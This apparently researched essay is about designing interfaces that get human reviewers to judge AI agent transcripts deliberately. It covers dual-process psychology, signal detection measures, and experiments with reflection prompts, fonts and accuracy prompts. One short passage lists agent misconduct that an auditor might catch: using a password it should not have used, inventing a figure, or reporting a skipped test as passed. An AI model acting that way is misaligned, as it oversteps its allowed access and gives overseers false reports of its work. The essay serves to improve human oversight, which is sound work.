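# Designing oversight interfaces that prompt deliberate rather than intuitive human judgment

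## Intuitive and deliberate judgment, and the work of checking an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or using a browser. Its transcript is the record of its messages, written reasoning, actions and results, and usually ends with a short summary of the work. A person must then accept or reject the work on a screen called the oversight interface. The interface's designer decides what that person sees first, what they must click to see, and what they must do before they can approve the work. These choices might lead people to reason about the work instead of approving it on a quick impression, though they may not find more of its faults as a result.

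A reviewer might open a transcript of 150 steps. According to the last message, the agent compared prices at four shops, put the cheapest printer in the cart and applied a discount code. In a quick check, the reviewer reads little beyond that message. They see that it answers the request and that the price looks plausible, then scroll through the steps and notice nothing odd. In a careful check, the reviewer tries to confirm each statement in the message. They open the cart, find the step where the agent entered the code and look at the page that came back. They also look for things missing from the summary, such as a fifth shop whose page never loaded.

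Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm do this sort of checking with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that uses a browser. Some were thorough and others cursory. Many looked mainly at the final result, or checked the details only when something in the result seemed wrong. One participant, ordering a pizza, added two side dishes. The log recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant could have caught the error by checking the cart, but not by reading the log more slowly. Another participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

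### Two kinds of judgment

An intuitive judgment is made quickly, with little effort, on a first impression. A deliberate judgment, which psychologists also call reflective, is slower and takes attention and working memory (the small store of information a person holds in mind while using it). Dual-process theories explain thinking as an interplay of the two, but they differ on what makes a person switch from one to the other. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) contrasts recognising your maths teacher at the classroom door, which takes no effort, with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places, for which no answer comes to mind immediately.

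The interesting problems are those where an answer does spring to mind but is wrong. In Frederick's best-known one, people have to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat is $1.00 dearer. Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* is 5 cents.

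This problem and two others with the same kind of trap make up the Cognitive Reflection Test. Frederick gave it to 3,428 people, most of them undergraduates. A third got none right and 17% got all three. People who wrongly answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while people who correctly answered 5 cents guessed 62%. Those who got it wrong thought it was easier, so a reviewer who plans to slow down when something feels difficult may not slow down for a problem like this.

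Meyer and Frederick returned to the bat-and-ball problem in 2023 with 59 more studies. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) describes two of their variants, with the prices multiplied by a hundred. In one, people read a suggestion to consider whether the answer could be $5, and most still wrote $10. In the other, they read the correct answer and an instruction to type it in, and 23% still got it wrong. Some of these people were presumably not reading, which can happen with reviewers too. Meyer and Frederick sort respondents into the reflective, who solve the problem at once; the careless, who correct themselves when told they are wrong; and the hopeless, who do not. A prompt to think again can help only the careless.

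The bat and ball problem is an imperfect example of intuition, though. Byrd points out in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that people often know they reached 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10. When Byrd's research group had people think aloud, rates of correct but unreflective answers ranged from around 20% to 80% depending on the test, with the higher rates on the bat and ball problem. A quick judgment can be correct, and an experienced reviewer's first impression may be quite valuable.

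Errors are also harder to find in an agent's transcript than in this puzzle, which matters for all work based on the puzzle. Nearly everyone who rejects 10 cents goes on to find 5 cents, because the check is a single subtraction. A reviewer who distrusts a summary still has 150 steps to search and may not know what a fault would look like.

People also differ in how much they engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they find the notion of thinking abstractly appealing. The Cognitive Reflection Test instead records what people do. Among the 944 people who took both, Frederick found a correlation of only 0.22 between the two measures.

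### Three review tasks

A reviewer can check an agent's work while the agent is running, when it has finished, or some time later, and the job is different in each case.

During a run, the reviewer gets approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action, such as deleting a folder or paying for tickets, before the agent takes it. The agent waits while the reviewer decides, often with little information about what led up to the action. Refusing a harmful action prevents the harm. But the prompts may come many times an hour, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

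Judging a finished result means deciding whether an answer, a file or a piece of code is right. Reviewers can check it against outside evidence, but they may not think to do so. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people completed tasks and asked whether each answer was correct. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A list of steps can show people that the plan was sensible, but that is poor evidence that the agent carried it out properly.

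An auditor reads the transcript afterwards and checks the agent's conduct as well as its results. The agent may have used a password it should not have used, made up a figure it could not find, or reported a skipped test as passed, even if the final result is good. The auditor has the whole record and no agent waiting, but the record is long and any harm has already happened. An audit is also harder to score than the single yes-or-no decision an approval prompt calls for, because an auditor can reject a transcript for the wrong reason and miss the real fault.

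### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for rejecting

Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to score how well people tell two kinds of item apart. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI and need to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. Rejecting faulty work is a hit, and rejecting sound work is a false alarm. Accepting faulty work is a miss, usually called overreliance when the work comes from an AI system. The overreliance rate is therefore one minus the hit rate, and a reviewer who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero.

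In signal detection theory, each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some sound outputs look odd, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any output that looks more suspicious than a set threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the threshold increases both hits (faulty outputs rejected) and false alarms (sound outputs rejected). *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) states that the only way to increase hits while reducing false alarms is to shrink the overlap.

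The measure *d′* (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. A *d′* of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty work from sound work at all. It is a measure of discernment: how well a person separates good items from bad ones, as distinct from how readily they reject everything. A companion measure, *c*, is minus one half of the sum of the same two *z* values and gives the position of the threshold. A lower *c* means a reviewer readier to reject. (Signs differ between papers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative value marks someone inclined to accept.)

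In a hypothetical example, an interface designer adds a warning that the agent may have made mistakes. Reviewers then catch 45% of the faulty outputs, up from 30%, but they also reject 20% of the sound outputs, up from 5%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |
| *d′* | −0.524 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.12 | −0.126 − (−0.842) ≈ 0.72 |
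| *c* | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Faulty outputs rejected, of 100 | 30 | 45 |
| Sound outputs rejected, of 9,900 | 495 | 1,980 |
| Share of rejections that are right | about 6% | about 2% |

The reviewers now catch more faults, but they have become worse at telling faulty work from sound work. If their *d′* had stayed at 1.12 and they had only become suspicious enough to reject 20% of sound work, they would have caught about 61% of the faults.

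The lower rows of the table assume that 1 output in 100 is faulty. Before the warning, 30 of 525 rejections are correct; after it, 45 of 2,025 are. Someone has to investigate each rejection, and when 98 in 100 are mistaken, they may well stop taking them seriously. Overall accuracy falls from 94% to 80% in the example, but it is not a useful guide at this fault rate because a reviewer who approved everything without looking would score 99%.

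The warning may still be worth using in some settings. It adds 15 caught faults and 1,485 needless rejections, or 99 for each fault, which could be worthwhile if a missed fault means a wiped database. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers this trade-off in European law, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on a machine. Measures against that tendency may lead people to discount good output, but the paper suggests that erring in that direction may better fit the purpose of oversight. That is a defensible choice of threshold, but it does not improve anyone's ability to see faults, which requires a different remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually their threshold has moved, but remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had instead become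 worse at seeing the faults.

A study that reports only one number can easily miss how an overseer's judgment has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that an accuracy score can change in the same way whether overseers have become better at telling errors from correct work or just more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI recommendation can change how much evidence people require without changing their overall performance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion, and proposes mixing true but surprising statements with the errors and scoring people on both.

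*d′* is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both faulty and sound work. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread particularly doubtful, and it can be tested with graded ratings but not with yes-or-no decisions. The moved threshold could therefore, in principle, explain part of the fall in *d′* from 1.12 to 0.72. *d′* is also hard to calculate when a test contains few faults. With only two, a reviewer often catches both or neither, which gives a hit rate of 1 or 0, and *z* is infinite at both values. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults before calculating the hit rate, and adjusts the false-alarm rate in the same way.

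In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven problems of the bat-and-ball type and an optional chatbot. They had secretly set up the chatbot to give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others. People who consulted it overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. Pooled across participants, these rates give a *d′* of roughly 0.6 and an overreliance rate of 79.8%.

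The second figure should be compared with how people did unaided, because the chatbot made the mistakes people make on their own. Participants with no chatbot got only 45.8% of the problems right. Those who had access to one got 31.5% right on the problems where it was set to be wrong, so the harm done by the bad advice is closer to 14 percentage points than to 80. People with a higher need for cognition did better on those problems and opened the chatbot less often, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference in how readily they followed it once they had opened it. People who enjoy thinking may therefore consult the chatbot less without being better at checking its answers.

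### Slower, more effortful, more suspicious, more accurate

An interface can make people slower, make them think more about the work, make them readier to reject it, or make them more accurate, and it can produce one of these outcomes without the others. A forced wait certainly makes people slower, but they may not spend the time thinking about the work, and if they do, they may only become readier to reject it. Greater accuracy here means a higher *d′*, so that people catch more faults at the same rate of false alarms or raise fewer false alarms while catching as many faults.

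Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, measured some of these outcomes separately in an online experiment with 3,667 people and five reasoning problems, including the bat and ball problem. One group could not submit an answer until 20 seconds had passed. They took a median of 139 seconds to complete the five problems, compared with about 90 in the control groups, but scored only 0.02 standard deviations higher, a negligible difference. Another group read an instruction to rely on reason rather than emotion. They rated themselves 0.93 standard deviations more reflective than the controls did when asked afterwards how much they had relied on reason and how much on gut reactions, but their scores were only 0.01 standard deviations higher.

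## Theory and laboratory tests of what makes people stop and think

A forced wait and an instruction to use reason barely raised scores in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment. Both are easy to build into an interface, so it would be useful to know why they failed. The answer depends on what normally makes a person stop and think, which psychologists still debate.

### The standard account and its missing switch

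According to the standard account, people answer intuitively by default, and deliberation corrects the answer if it is wrong. Because deliberation takes effort, which people avoid, the correction often doesn't happen. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of two trays of marbles. You win a prize if you draw a red marble, and you can draw from a small tray with 1 red marble among 10 or a large tray with 9 among 100. The small tray gives a 10% chance and the large tray 9%, but people often pick the large one because it holds more red marbles. On the standard account, comparing the proportions requires deliberation, and most people don't deliberate enough to do it.

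De Neys asks how people could know that they need to deliberate. If only deliberation can produce the right answer, people cannot notice that their hunch conflicts with it until they have already deliberated. Theorists have proposed several solutions. One is that a low-effort kind of deliberation monitors hunches. But if low effort is enough to find the right answer, the effortful kind is unnecessary, and if it is not enough, there is nothing to compare the hunch with. Adding a third system to compare intuition and deliberation leads to the same problem. Another proposal is that people always deliberate in parallel with intuition, but then they would waste effort on easy problems, and their quick answers would have to wait for the slow ones. A final proposal is that people switch to deliberation only when someone tells them to. This is at least coherent, but some people find the right answer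 without being told to deliberate.

People sometimes stop and think when something contradicts their expectations. If you expect a new colleague called Sue to be a woman and then hear that Sue is a man, you will think again. An error message in a transcript can have the same effect on a reviewer, but the difficult cases are those where no such message appears.

### People who are right at once

De Neys's solution is to drop the assumption that the right answer needs deliberation. Much of the evidence comes from the two-response method, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook used in 2011. People see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind. To keep them from deliberating, the experimenter usually sets a short deadline, gives them something to hold in memory, or does both. They then see the problem again, think for as long as they like and give a final answer.

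People who end with the right answer to the bat-and-ball problem and others like it have usually given that answer the first time, which is evidence against the idea that they get there by deliberating to correct a wrong intuition. Some people do correct themselves on reflection, but De Neys describes this as rare. People who give the wrong answer often seem to have some sense of the right one. They take longer and feel less confident than on matched problems without a tempting wrong answer, although a few studies have failed to find this. When Lawson, Larrick and Soll made it hard for people to deliberate on a wide range of such problems, accuracy fell only from 62% to 52%.

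People may have deliberated a little before the deadline. De Neys concedes that nobody can rule this out, because the theory sets no time at which intuition ends. This is a real concern for Isler and Yilmaz, who included two versions of the method in their experiment. They asked for a first answer within 5 seconds, but the median time was 8 or 9 seconds and only about a quarter of answers met the limit.

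Their version included a control group that answered once at its own pace, which two-response studies often lack. The hurried first answers were worse than the controls' answers, by 0.39 standard deviations in the standard version. The final answers were better than the first ones but no better than the controls'. So the apparent benefit of a second look was only a recovery from having been rushed. The same recovery could look like a benefit in an oversight study that compared reviewers' snap verdicts with their considered ones but had no group working normally.

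In the studies that De Neys reviews, deliberation clearly helped people justify answers that they had got right at once but often struggled to explain. This is useful even if the verdict stays the same, because a reviewer who rejects an agent's work usually has to tell someone what is wrong with it.

These results also suggest that good reviewers may have better first impressions than other people, without being any better at restraining them. De Neys thinks people acquire such intuitions by practising a deliberate method until it becomes automatic, as adults have done with 3 × 10. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it so far. If it is right, practice on real faults could help reviewers more than reminders to slow down.

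### De Neys's model, step by step

Once intuition can produce more than one answer, a switch becomes possible. The model starts with a problem that calls up two intuitions, with strengths *I*₁ and *I*₂ between 0 and 1. An intuition is stronger the more practice has tied it to the features of the problem. The person then registers, without effort, how close the two are in strength:

$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

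A person starts to deliberate if their uncertainty, *U*, reaches a threshold, *d* (unrelated to the *d′* of signal detection theory). Otherwise, they give the stronger answer without deliberating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.6. For one person, the large tray has a pull of 0.7 and the small tray 0.5, so *U* is 0.8 and they start to deliberate. Once they work out that 1 in 10 beats 9 in 100, the small tray's pull rises to 0.9 and the large tray's falls to 0.2. *U* drops to 0.3, which is below the threshold, so they stop deliberating and choose the small tray. For another person, the large tray starts with a pull of 0.8 and the small tray 0.2. *U* is only 0.4, so this person takes the large tray, perhaps with slight unease. The model can therefore explain why people sometimes sense that an answer is questionable and give it anyway.

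Deliberation need not lead to the right answer. A person may use it to hold back one of the intuitions or work through a calculation, but they may also use it to look for arguments for the answer they already prefer. If they find one, *U* falls and they stop deliberating, more convinced than before. If they find none, the preferred answer weakens, the two intuitions become closer in strength, and they think for longer.

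De Neys also mentions a proposal that a dominant intuition fades by itself if a person does not act on it, so holding back an answer lets a competing intuition overtake it. This would make forced waits promising, but only when the person already has a competing intuition. Isler and Yilmaz's result counts against the proposal, at least for waits of 10 or 20 seconds.

De Neys describes the formula as a sketch. Two weak intuitions of 0.1 give the same *U* as two strong ones of 0.9, which seems wrong, and De Neys suggests multiplying *U* by both strengths. But this breaks the model for problems that prompt only one intuition. The other strength is then zero, which makes the product zero, so a person with a single weak hunch would never stop to think. The original formula handles such cases more sensibly, giving a *U* of 0.8 for a single hunch of 0.2 and 1 for no hunch at all.

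### The feeling of being right

Valerie Thompson had proposed a trigger of this kind more than a decade earlier. In her account, an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness. People tend to accept the answer when the feeling is strong and are more likely to think further when it is weak. The feeling depends on whether other answers compete, as in De Neys's model, and on how quickly and easily the answer came, but not on whether the answer is correct.

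Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, object that De Neys has rebuilt part of an existing theory, meta-reasoning, which covers how people monitor and control their own thinking in general. They also raise a case that his formula handles badly. In De Neys's model, people stop because their answers are weak or evenly matched, but people can also be certain that something is wrong without having another answer to put in its place. You may not know the capital of Botswana (Gaborone), but you are probably sure that it isn't Edinburgh. A firefighter may suddenly feel strongly that something is wrong and that everyone must leave the building. Reviewers rely on this ability when, for example, they see that a laptop priced at $4 must be a mistake without knowing what the laptop costs.

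Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, press on two other points. They complain that De Neys leaves the threshold unexplained, although research has already shown that time pressure, memory load, instructions, relevant knowledge and anxiety all affect how long people think and what they choose. And if people deliberate until their uncertainty falls below a threshold, someone who cannot solve a problem should never stop. (De Neys does see this difficulty, and suggests that people lose interest as the cost mounts.)

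Ackerman's own model has two stopping rules. People stop when their confidence in an answer reaches a target level, which drops as time passes. They also stop when they reach a limit on how long they will spend on one item. At that point, they may say they don't know or ask for help rather than give an answer they have little confidence in.

If this holds for reviewers, someone who starts a long transcript wanting to be 90% sure may settle for 70% after half an hour. Time spent would then be a poor sign of how well founded a verdict is, because the hardest transcripts would take the longest and still end in the least certain verdicts. A screen that offers only "approve" and "reject" also prevents reviewers from answering "I can't tell", which is sometimes correct.

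### Whether there are two processes at all

Some psychologists think intuition and deliberation are the same process with different settings. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested this with 128 people, who each chose between two stocks 60 times. For each choice, four experts had marked each stock with a plus or a minus, and the screen showed how often each expert had been right before. Forst and Glöckner asked roughly half the participants to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the rest to decide consciously and take their time. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds per choice and made the better choice 91% of the time, compared with 5.6 seconds and 87% for the intuitive group.

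Forst and Glöckner then looked for the method that best explained each person's choices, speed and confidence. Some of the methods were step-by-step rules, such as following the best expert who has a preference, or counting the pluses. The other was a network in which the experts' marks and the two stocks strengthen or weaken one another until they form the most coherent picture. The network best explained the results of 59% of participants. People in the deliberate group were not reliably more likely to use step-by-step rules, and the network predicted their decision times better than those of the intuitive group.

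With 61 and 67 people in the groups, finding no shift in strategy is weak evidence by itself. The better fit to the deliberate group is more persuasive, because a theory with a separate rule-based process would predict the opposite. The study had no group with neutral instructions, so the four-point gain in accuracy may mean that hurrying made people less accurate, rather than that thinking made them more accurate. Isler and Yilmaz had a control group, so they can separate the two effects in their own data. Participants told to rely on reason scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those told to rely on emotion, but nearly all of that gap came from the emotion group, which scored 0.53 below the controls.

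Mike Oaksford, in a commentary published with De Neys's paper, uses the bat-and-ball problem to argue that reasoning is a single process. The subtraction that gives 10 cents is also the first step in the algebra, and its result is twice the price of the ball. On this reading, people who answer 10 cents have done the first step correctly but stopped too early. This fits the finding that people who get a second chance tend to guess below 10 cents.

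De Neys regards his argument as independent of this dispute, and interface designers probably don't need to settle it either. Both sides accept that people decide quickly and confidently when the evidence in front of them agrees and slow down when it conflicts, and this matters more for oversight than the dispute does. Forst and Glöckner add that, in the network model, extra information can even speed up a decision if it makes the evidence more coherent.

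### A prediction for fluent AI text

These theories fairly clearly predict how a reviewer would respond to a summary written by an AI agent, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose the summary states that the agent applied a discount code and that the total came to $84. The reviewer finds this plausible, with a strength of 0.8, and nothing on the screen prompts a competing intuition. *U* is then 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the reviewer accepts the summary without stopping to think. If the code had failed but the agent had written the same sentence, the calculation would be the same.

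A designer who wants the reviewer to stop and think could try to lower the threshold for deliberation or raise *U*. An instruction to be careful can presumably only lower the threshold. To make the reviewer think about this summary, the instruction would have to lower the threshold to 0.2, but then nearly every summary, sound or faulty, would trigger deliberation, which reviewers could not sustain for long.

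Raising *U* requires evidence that can conflict with the summary, such as the total from the real shopping cart displayed next to the total the agent reported. The two figures agree when the work is sound and differ when it is faulty, so the reviewer's effort goes to the cases that need it. This should improve discernment and not only the readiness to reject. However, the designer has to know in advance which evidence to show. Adding more of the agent's own account could have the opposite effect, because 20 more steps that all agree with the summary make the picture more coherent, which by Forst and Glöckner's reasoning would lead to quicker approval.

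Nor does a conflict guarantee a good outcome. The participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study who noticed the unofficial website trusted it anyway.

### Training, justification and payment

Isler and Yilmaz's experiment had 18 conditions, including the two forced waits and the instruction to use reason, and others did raise scores. The table compares the conditions designed to make people more reflective. Mean scores are calculated from the share of people who got each number of problems right, and the last column gives the difference from the combined control groups in standard deviations.

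| What participants did | Median time on the five problems | Mean score out of 5 | Difference from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control groups | about 90 s | 2.2 | |
| Long training beforehand | 127 s | 3.2 | 0.58 |
| Short training beforehand | 113 s | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Wrote a justification for each answer | 389 s | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Earned £0.20 for each right answer | 105 s | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Recalled a time when careful reasoning paid off | 109 s | 2.3 | 0.06 |
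| Waited at least 20 s per problem | 139 s | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Followed an instruction to rely on reason | 105 s | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Waited at least 10 s per problem | 100 s | 2.2 | −0.01 |

The long training used three trick questions: how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah), whether a man who sounds like an engineer but comes from a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers is more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer, and whether sharks or horses kill more people. After each question, participants saw the right answer and an explanation of the error. At the end, they wrote four sentences on what they had learned. After this training, 25% of participants got all five test problems right, compared with 9% in the control groups. The short training gave the right answers without the explanations or the writing, and had about half the effect.

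Written justification and payment had similar, small effects, but justification took much more time. People who justified their answers spent more than four times as long on the problems as the controls, while those working for money spent about 15 seconds more in total. Both results are somewhat fragile, because each condition differed reliably from only one of the two control groups when Isler and Yilmaz compared them separately.

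Justification was the only condition that reduced ordinary mistakes, meaning wrong answers other than the tempting one. But the timing of the writing seems to matter. In one of the two-response versions, participants gave a hurried answer, then wrote a justification while confirming or revising it. Their final scores were level with the controls', and they made more ordinary mistakes. Perhaps they used the writing to defend the answer they had already given, which is one of the uses of deliberation that De Neys describes. The difference is small, with about 200 people in each condition, so this is only tentative evidence for asking reviewers for their reasons before their verdict.

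Lowering people's scores was easier than raising them. A 10-second deadline lowered scores by 0.38 standard deviations, a 5-second deadline by 0.46, and having to remember a pattern of dots by about 0.2. Adding 20 seconds to a review may therefore do nothing, while removing a reason to hurry could help quite a lot.

Participants' reports of how much they relied on reason were a poor guide to their performance. Those who received the short training or the payment scored better than the controls but did not report relying on reason any more than the controls did. The instruction to use reason changed participants' reports but not their scores. A survey asking reviewers whether a new interface made them more careful could therefore miss a real improvement or suggest one that had not occurred.

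Two years earlier, Isler, Yilmaz and a colleague ran a smaller experiment with 1,748 people. It used four puzzles that depend more on careful reading than on arithmetic, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (the answer is second). Compared with people who went straight to the puzzles, those who had the training scored 0.52 standard deviations higher, and those who justified their answers scored 0.47 higher. Doing both raised scores by 0.54, hardly more than either alone. Neither waiting nor recalling a memory made a reliable difference. People could ignore the 20-second wait, and about a third of answers came before it ended, so the wait might have failed because people skipped it. The later experiment made it impossible to answer early, and the wait still had no effect.

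The effect of asking people to justify their answers shrank from 0.47 to 0.19 between the two experiments. The puzzles may be the reason. Someone who has to explain an answer about a race will probably reread the question, and rereading is most of what it takes to solve that puzzle. Isler and Yilmaz also list earlier studies in which justification had no effect or made decisions worse.

A larger problem with applying these results to oversight is that the tempting answer is wrong in all five problems of the main experiment. Someone who learned only to distrust their first answer would tend to score higher, and on the two problems with just two options, rejecting the tempting answer is the same as choosing the right one. In signal detection terms, the test can measure hits but not false alarms, so the training may only have made people more suspicious. The training also taught people about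 trick questions shortly before they were tested on more of them. Isler and Yilmaz acknowledge that it may have worked because of this similarity and may not carry over to other tasks.

### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease makes people feel they are right, making a text harder to read might make them think. Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre reported this effect in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton students the three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test, printed in a clear font for half the students and a hard-to-read font for the other half. Students solved an average of 1.90 problems with the clear font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. Alter and colleagues proposed that people mistake difficulty in reading for difficulty in the problem, and so think harder. The result appeared in three bestselling books, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

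Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people in total. People solved an average of 1.43 problems with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, which rules out an effect large enough to matter in practice. None of the 16 repeat experiments found a significant benefit.

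They also worked out where the original result probably came from. It rested entirely on one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the poor font solved, compared with 4 of the 20 with the clear font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students solved it, so the students with the clear font had done unusually badly, most likely by chance. If they had solved it at the usual rate, the result would not have been statistically significant (*p* = 0.36 instead of 0.03).

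Meyer and colleagues found no sign of the effect even in people able enough to benefit from further thought, the only group in which its defenders suggested it appears. Yale students averaged 2.16 with the normal font and 2.09 with the poor one, and neither intelligence test items nor reported maths scores identified a group that benefited.

People took slightly longer with the poor font, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but the extra time could easily have been spent just reading the bad print. A study that measured only time might have reported this as a success. Meyer and colleagues thought the evidence favoured the idea that such fonts at least help people remember what they read, but that idea has not held up well. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* cites a later meta-analysis of 25 articles that found no effect on recall, and *A Distributional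 Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* lists several failures to find any benefit from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to aid memory.

The failure of the font experiments narrows the prediction about AI text. "Fluent" can mean that a text is easy to read or that its content hangs together, and the experiments varied only the ease of reading. Under De Neys's model, one would roughly expect this to fail, since an ugly font doesn't suggest an alternative to the intuitive answer of 10 cents. If so, the danger in an agent's summary would be that it shows no conflicts, and making the prose clumsy or the print small would not help.

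### What short puzzles leave out

Nearly all of these experiments use problems a few lines long, each with one known answer and everything needed to solve it on the screen. Participants finish the set in a few minutes. The results provide little evidence about whether a trained reviewer would still apply the lesson an hour into a transcript, or after 50 transcripts with nothing wrong in them.

Failure to stop and think is often not the only obstacle, even on these puzzles, although they make it look that way. In two of their experiments, Meyer and colleagues told participants that the tempting answers to all three problems were wrong and let them try again. That is far more help than any interface can give, because it amounts to pointing at the faulty line. Only 2,145 of 5,325 people then had all three right. The others had reason to deliberate and knew where to do it, but they lacked the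 method, or perhaps the patience, to find the answer.

Reviewers of professional work will often lack the knowledge that would make them doubt their first impression. Suppose an agent converts a file of appointment times and doesn't account for the clocks changing in March. A reviewer who has never met this problem has no competing intuition, and rereading the lines more slowly will not supply one. A colleague who has repaired such a file before may see the error immediately.

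## Survey experiments and platform trials of accuracy prompts and pauses

People can also have the knowledge they need and not use it. Some psychologists think this explains much of the false news people share on social media. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes one of them, Gordon Pennycook, as saying that people can often tell true news from false but "fail to even consider whether content is accurate" before they share it. If this inattention account is right, a platform could reduce the sharing of false news without telling anyone which stories are false. It could do so with an accuracy prompt, a message that gets people to think about accuracy at the right moment.

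Researchers have tested these prompts on far more people than have done reasoning puzzles in a laboratory, and a prompt would be very easy to add to an oversight screen. Its usefulness there depends on whether reviewers approve faulty work for the same reason that people share false news.

### The gap between judging and sharing

In March 2020, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic, laid out like Facebook posts (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*). They asked one group whether each headline was accurate and another whether they would share it. The first group judged about two-thirds of the headlines correctly. The second distinguished far less between true and false headlines, and was willing to share false ones that people could apparently have recognised as false if asked. *Shifting attention to accuracy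 can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) also found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on people's judgments of its accuracy but little effect on their intention to share it.

The gap could also arise because people knowingly share false stories that are funny or that embarrass the other party. A reminder about accuracy should do little to change that kind of sharing, so its effect is a test of the inattention account. In a second experiment, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues asked some participants to rate the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19 before the sharing task. This nearly tripled the difference in sharing between true and false headlines, but from a very low starting point, raising it from 0.05 standard deviations to 0.14.

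### Twenty experiments from one research group

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 eligible experiments that their group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The most frequently tested prompt came from the COVID-19 experiment, in which people rate one neutral headline before they start. Other prompts asked people how important it was to them to share only accurate news, told them that most other respondents thought it very important, or showed them a 30-second video or a short list of tips. None of the prompts gave information about the headlines in the sharing task.

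Participants then saw true and false headlines one at a time and said how likely they would be to share each, usually on a six-point scale. Pennycook and Rand rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and computed sharing discernment as the difference between two averages:

$$\text{sharing discernment} = \text{mean sharing of true headlines} - \text{mean sharing of false headlines}$$

| | No prompt | After a prompt |
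|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| Sharing discernment | 0.055 | 0.095 |

The statistical model gives slightly different figures, with a baseline discernment of 0.053 and an increase of 0.038, or 72%. The result sounds smaller on other measures. The intention to share false headlines fell by 10%, and the average answer about a false headline moved by about 0.17 of a point on a six-point scale. The small change in the sharing of true headlines could easily be due to chance.

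Sharing discernment, the difference between people's average willingness to share true and false headlines, is a cruder measure than *d′*. If people became half as willing to share everything, discernment would halve, even though they could tell true from false as well as before. But because the measure includes true headlines, a prompt that only made people reluctant to share could not raise it.

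For 15 of the experiments, Pennycook and Rand had ratings from other people of how accurate each headline seemed. The less accurate a headline seemed, the more the prompt reduced its sharing, with an average correlation of 0.77. This is consistent with the prompt making people act on an opinion they already hold. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that a prompt will therefore not help with a false story that most of the audience believes. This limit may also explain why the sharing of true headlines did not rise, because in some of the earlier tests people rated only about 60% of the true headlines as accurate.

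The prompts also helped people more if they did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, although those who got every problem wrong still gained 0.030. Eight of the experiments included attention checks. Among the third of participants who failed most of these checks, the prompt had no detectable effect (0.007, compared with 0.039 for the rest). The checks came after the prompt, which could distort the comparison, but it is plausible that people who skim everything also skim the prompt.

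### Tests by critics and outsiders

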